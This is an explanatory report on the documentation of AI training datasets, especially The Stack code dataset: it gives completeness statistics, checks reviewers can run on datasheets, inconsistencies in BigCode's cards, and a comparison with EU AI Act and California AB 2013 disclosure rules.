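The newer *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain* (Kapitsaki, 2026) is less encouraging. It analysed 11,682 datasets that had a card and at least 500 downloads. Only 3.5 percent described their source data, and 6.8 percent had a section on bias and limitations, according to the summary by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues.

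The best evidence on individual datasheet questions is older. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, first presented at a conference in 2023, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets from four websites for information that largely follows the datasheet questions.

| Information on the download page | Datasets that had it |
|---|---|
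| Tasks people have already used the data for | 95 of 100 |
| Description of the instances | 92 of 100 |
| Period of collection | 19 of 100 |
| Who funded the dataset | 6 of 100 |
| Uses to avoid | 2 of 100 |
| Ethical review | 1 of 100 |
| Errata, or what happens to older versions | 0 of 100 |
| Consent | 2 of the 38 about people |
| Impact on the people in the data | None |

Creators mostly describe what the data is good for and leave out how they got it. Rondina and colleagues also found that creators tend to fill in whatever fields the website provides. Hugging Face's template, as Yang and colleagues reproduce it, has 17 subheadings, including one for personal information and one for social impact. None covers notice, consent, ethical review or the effect on people in the data. A team could therefore complete the template without saying whether it contacted any of those people.

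Tracing a dataset to its origin is no easier. In *The Operationalization Gap*, Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von Saß and colleagues (2026) checked 29,000 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face and Zenodo, a research archive, for a responsible party, a statement of origin and a way to trace the data. Descriptions with all three were exceptionally rare, even for datasets used to train models.

### Why teams skip the work

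Poor documentation often harms people who did not write it. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports interviews in which practitioners complained of wasting time tracing the source or meaning of data, and described updating documentation as labour-intensive admin work that they did not want to do. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites an earlier study of 45 practitioners in 28 organisations, who named documentation among their biggest challenges and found the documentation of public datasets "never sufficient".

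Often nobody is responsible for the datasheet. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of industry research, lists unclear ownership among persistent problems, along with inconsistent standards between teams. This probably explains a lot about datasheets for mined code, where a few engineers run the crawl and then move on to training a model. A reviewer can learn a fair amount from whether a datasheet names a person responsible for it.

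### Checks that a reviewer can run

A reviewer should read the documents a datasheet links to before marking a question unanswered. Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, scored the public documentation of 26 code models on 20 ethical topics. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 from the model cards alone, and 2.82 when they also read the papers and other documents the cards referred to. Judged by the cards alone, newer releases also looked less open than older ones, with 14 large drops in disclosure and 7 large gains. With the linked documents included, there were 7 large drops and 16 large gains. But some linked documents described a different model or version, so a reviewer has to check what each one covers.

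The most useful test of the data itself is to trace a random sample of files to their source. In the third version of The Stack, a reviewer can use the repository path, commit ID and file path to open the same file on GitHub and compare. Hugging Face lets users stream the data, which avoids a 15.9-terabyte download, but the first few hundred rows are not a random sample. Placeholders in the text are expected differences. A repository that has disappeared is not an error in the dataset, but the share of such repositories is worth reporting, because users can no longer find those projects' copyright notices. If 300 randomly drawn files all match, the true error rate is probably below 1 percent. (At 95 percent confidence, the limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.)

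In *SIEVE*, Mbodji, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of evidence in the documentation of five code datasets. Users couldn't learn from the card for the second version of The Stack whether entries still led to a repository and commit, or whether the code would build. They propose replacing such cards with published test results. Volunteers would check items picked with a public random seed, so that nobody can choose convenient ones. They would stop when the confidence interval for the share of faulty items is entirely below or above a set tolerance, such as 0.5 percent.

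The paper's own example shows why others should redo the arithmetic. For a hypothetical 7 faulty items in 2,500, it gives an upper limit of 0.48 percent, just inside the tolerance. An ordinary 95 percent interval for those numbers reaches 0.58 percent, and the paper's formula, which must stay valid however often people look at the results, gives about 0.8 percent. Both exceed the tolerance, so the verdict should be "pending", not "clean".

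Reviewers should sample the part of the dataset they intend to use. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes XTREMESPEECH, a dataset from four countries with otherwise exemplary documentation. In its Kenyan part, agreement between annotators was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The third version of The Stack covers 713 programming languages, so a sample of 300 files from the whole dataset would contain no files in most of them.

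Dividing a dataset's size by its token count is a quick way to check its totals. The third version has 15.9 terabytes and 4.9 trillion tokens, or 3.2 bytes per token. The second version has a similar ratio, 3.6, if its 2.0 terabytes contain 550 billion tokens. The rival figure of 900 billion would give 2.2, so it probably includes text from outside the code files. At about 3.5 bytes per token, the first version's 200 billion tokens would take up 0.7 terabytes. The training set must therefore have been only about a quarter of the 2.9 terabytes left after near-deduplication, which a reader of the comparison table could easily miss.

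A reviewer can test redaction by searching a sample for email addresses that the detector missed, then comparing its recall on the sample with its published recall. Suppose the sample has 1,000 email placeholders and 40 missed addresses. At StarPII's published precision, about 977 of the placeholders replaced real addresses, so the detector found 977 of 1,017, or 96 percent, compared with 98.9 percent in BigCode's test. Reviewers can also search for their own names and usernames.

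A reviewer should also test whether removal requests work. BigCode publishes a list of repositories whose owners asked for removal, and a reviewer can search the newest release for a hundred of them, by GitHub's numeric ID as well as by name. A reviewer with code in the dataset can submit a genuine request and record how long the reply takes. Anyone can upload a copy of a dataset under another account, so popular copies are also worth checking for the removed files.

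Comparing versions can reveal mistakes that no card mentions. An outsider who reran near-deduplication on one small programming language might have noticed the second version's bug years before its makers did. Mbodji and colleagues interviewed 18 people, mostly software researchers, and found that teams often abandon a bad dataset without telling anyone, and that some could no longer remember its name. A reviewer who finds a fault should therefore post it on the dataset's discussion page.

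### Errors in The Stack's documents

The Stack's makers have published far more about their data than most, so outsiders can check more of it. Several of their figures conflict, but a reader can usually work out which is right.

| Subject | One document | Another document | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal cut-off for release 1.2 | 9 February 2022 (card for the deduplicated release) | 9 February 2023 (project page) | 2023 |
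| Release 1.0 after near-deduplication | 1.5 TB (card) | 3 TB (project page) | 1.5 TB |
| Release 1.1 after near-deduplication | 3 TB (card) | 6 TB (project page) | 3 TB |
| Share of English | 94% of a sample of Python files (paper) | About 96% in Python files (card) | Unclear |

The 2022 date on BigCode's card is almost certainly a typing error, but a programmer who asked for removal in December 2022 and read only the card would conclude that BigCode ignored the request in release 1.2.

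The sizes probably conflict because BigCode's project page lists the totals from before near-deduplication as the totals after it. Kocetkov and colleagues give 3.1 terabytes before that step and 1.45 after it, which fits this explanation. The page's release history also stops at 1.2, although the card for the full first version lists release 1.3. A reader of the page would therefore think that BigCode had applied no removal requests since February 2023.

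The 96 percent figure for English is harder to reconcile, because the paper gives it for the data in general and the card gives it for Python files. The difference hardly matters for training a model, but it suggests that someone copied the number without checking what it measured, so a reviewer should be more careful with the card's other figures.

BigCode's card also misidentifies the code's authors in one place, as GitHub users who "created unique repository names" between January 2015 and March 2022. The list of repositories came from records of activity in those years, so it includes projects created earlier. The definition also omits people who only contributed to other people's projects. According to the card, the code contains no demographic information "or proxy information", but full names and comments are often clues to gender or origin, and the card lists comments in about 40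 human languages.

Some of the text is out of date. The card describes the work on personal information as still in progress and the governance work as ongoing "as of October 25th, 2022". Under "Contributions" it has the template's placeholder, "More Information Needed". None of these slips would disqualify the dataset, but they show that nobody maintains the card, even though its page recorded 20,100 downloads in a month.

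### Marking the third version's card

The table marks the card for the third version's training release against the datasheet's nine questions about people and the one on ethical review.

| Question | Mark | What Hugging Face provides |
|---|---|---|
| Does the dataset identify subpopulations? | Not answered | Nothing |
| Can a reader identify individuals? | Partly | A warning that emails, IP addresses and keys may remain, but no statement that the repository paths contain account names |
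| Does it contain sensitive data? | Partly | The same warning; nothing on health, beliefs or politics |
| Did the data come from the people directly? | Answered | A crawl of GitHub, with both source lists |
| Did anyone notify them? | Not answered | Nothing |
| Did they consent? | Not answered | Nothing |
| Can they withdraw? | Partly | A lookup tool and a request form; nothing on contributors or old copies |
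| Has anyone analysed the impact on them? | Not answered | A paragraph on the effects of code models |
| Was there an ethical review? | Not answered | Nothing |
| Are there limits on keeping the data? | Not answered | Nothing |

Reading the linked documents doesn't change these marks much. BigCode's Governance Card discusses consent, notice and interviews with developers at length, but it covers an earlier dataset that a different team collected. *ES-Trace* warns against crediting one release with another's documentation, and counting the card here would do that.

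The card has sections on source data, personal information, social impact, biases and limitations because Hugging Face's template does, and it has nothing on the subjects that the template leaves out. It is a good card by the site's standards, because it describes the source of its data in detail and hardly any others do. A reviewer could reasonably accept it for an experiment on removing duplicates, for example. A university or company that has to account for the people in its training data should ask Hugging Face for more, starting with a clear answer on whether those people consented (even if it is no), the date and wording of any notice, and the result of any impact assessment.

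### Whether to believe the answers

Creators write the datasheets for their own datasets, and nobody audits them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about disclosures by AI companies. Outsiders can't question a model to find out whether its developer obtained consent, and they may learn that a disclosure is false only when someone who knows the facts complains.

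The objection is weaker for an open code dataset than for a closed one, because anyone can check the file counts, licences, redaction and commit IDs. Notice, consent and impact analysis can't be checked from the files, so the reviewer depends on supporting documents. A dated notice in a web archive is reasonable evidence that the notice existed, but if the datasheet says only "We informed the community", a reviewer should treat the question of notice as unanswered.

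Gebru and colleagues described datasheets as an incomplete remedy for bias and harm, in part because finding bias often requires demographic information that creators don't have. They never presented a datasheet as proof of good practice. A false datasheet doesn't help users, but it at least records a specific claim that others can hold the creator accountable for.

A harder objection is that a datasheet can make poor collection look respectable. A team can copy millions of people's work, write "we did not ask for consent", and have a conference reviewer treat the question as answered. Something like this already happens with legal claims. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found only 211 dataset cards on Hugging Face that actually discussed the EU's AI Act. More than half of those made claims about compliance or who was responsible for it, typically in a sentence or two, without explaining how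 anyone had complied.

Reviewers can give each answer two marks, one for completeness and one for the practice it describes. An honest "no" on consent earns full marks for completeness and may still be a reason to reject the dataset. A blank should count against a team more than an admission does, or teams will learn to leave blanks. The marks don't settle the ethical question. If an institution thinks nobody should train on code without asking, no datasheet for The Stack could satisfy it, and it's better for the reviewer to write that than to look for faults in the datasheet.

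### Can a language model write it?

Language models can now write a fluent datasheet for any dataset, so reviewers will see more such datasheets. Given the files and the team's scripts, a model can probably draft most of the composition part and much of the preprocessing part.

The rest depends on what people have already written down, as Arda and colleagues found with papers about datasets. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tested the related task of writing model cards, and found that many more sections came out empty without the paper about the model. An empty section is the right result in that case, because it shows the reader that information is missing.

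Learning from existing documentation won't help much with the questions about people. The data cards that *AdaQE-CG* (2026) analyses are fairly complete on structure and collection but weak on privacy, legal matters and limitations. A model that imitates them could easily leave out consent or fill the gap with the usual sentence about GitHub's terms of service.

A language model may be more useful to a datasheet's reviewer than to its creator. In *ES-Trace*, a language model answers five yes-or-no questions about each topic in a document and must quote a passage for every yes. A program then rejects some of the answers that the passage doesn't support. A reviewer could use the same method on a long datasheet and read only the quoted passages, which would take much less time than reading all of it. Reviewers should also expect creators who drafted with a model to support every factual claim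 with a link or a file.

### What the law now requires

Two laws now require some developers to describe their training data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content using a European Commission template, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Free open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation duties, but providers of general-purpose ones must still publish this summary. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets.

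| | Datasheet | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Dataset creators, by choice | Providers of general-purpose models | Developers of generative AI |
| Origin of the data | Sources, method and sampling | Main datasets and most-scraped websites | Sources or owners, in summary |
| Rights of third parties | Restrictions on individual items | How the provider respects copyright opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it |
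| Notice and consent | Whether, how and in what words | No question | No question |
| Impact on people in the data | Yes | No question | No question |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $2,500 per violation |

Both laws require much less than a datasheet does on the matters that concern code authors. Under the EU template, a provider that scraped the web has to list the domains from which it took the most content. This is informative for news sites and blogs, but for code the entry could be a single line, "github.com", covering many millions of projects.

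In other ways the laws go further. They apply to companies that would not write a datasheet voluntarily, and they cover synthetic data, which developers generate with other models and which Gebru and colleagues did not ask about. AB 2013 also requires developers to disclose whether their datasets include personal information. Neither law binds a team that only releases a dataset, so Hugging Face owes no such summary for the third version of The Stack. A developer who trains a model on it does owe one, but can only pass on what the dataset card contains. Good documentation therefore makes compliance easier for everyone who uses the dataset.

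Companies have so far disclosed little detail under AB 2013. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, changing "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and allowing general ranges in place of exact counts. Shen and colleagues report that OpenAI posted a short document listing broad categories, such as public data and data from partners. In a brief statement covering products from Search to YouTube, Google concedes that the datasets may include copyrighted material. A programmer could not learn from either document whether the company had used GitHub.

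Enforcement in California is also weak, because the law names no agency to carry it out and sets no standard format. Shen and colleagues point out that a frank disclosure can invite a copyright or privacy lawsuit that costs far more than the penalty for a vague disclosure. The incentive to disclose is better in Europe, where fines are large and the template is fixed.

Neither law gives people a way to find out whether a particular file or repository was in the training data. Shen and colleagues argue that individuals need this access to protect their personal information or copyright, and that no current policy requires it. BigCode's lookup tool has let people check this for The Stack since November 2022.
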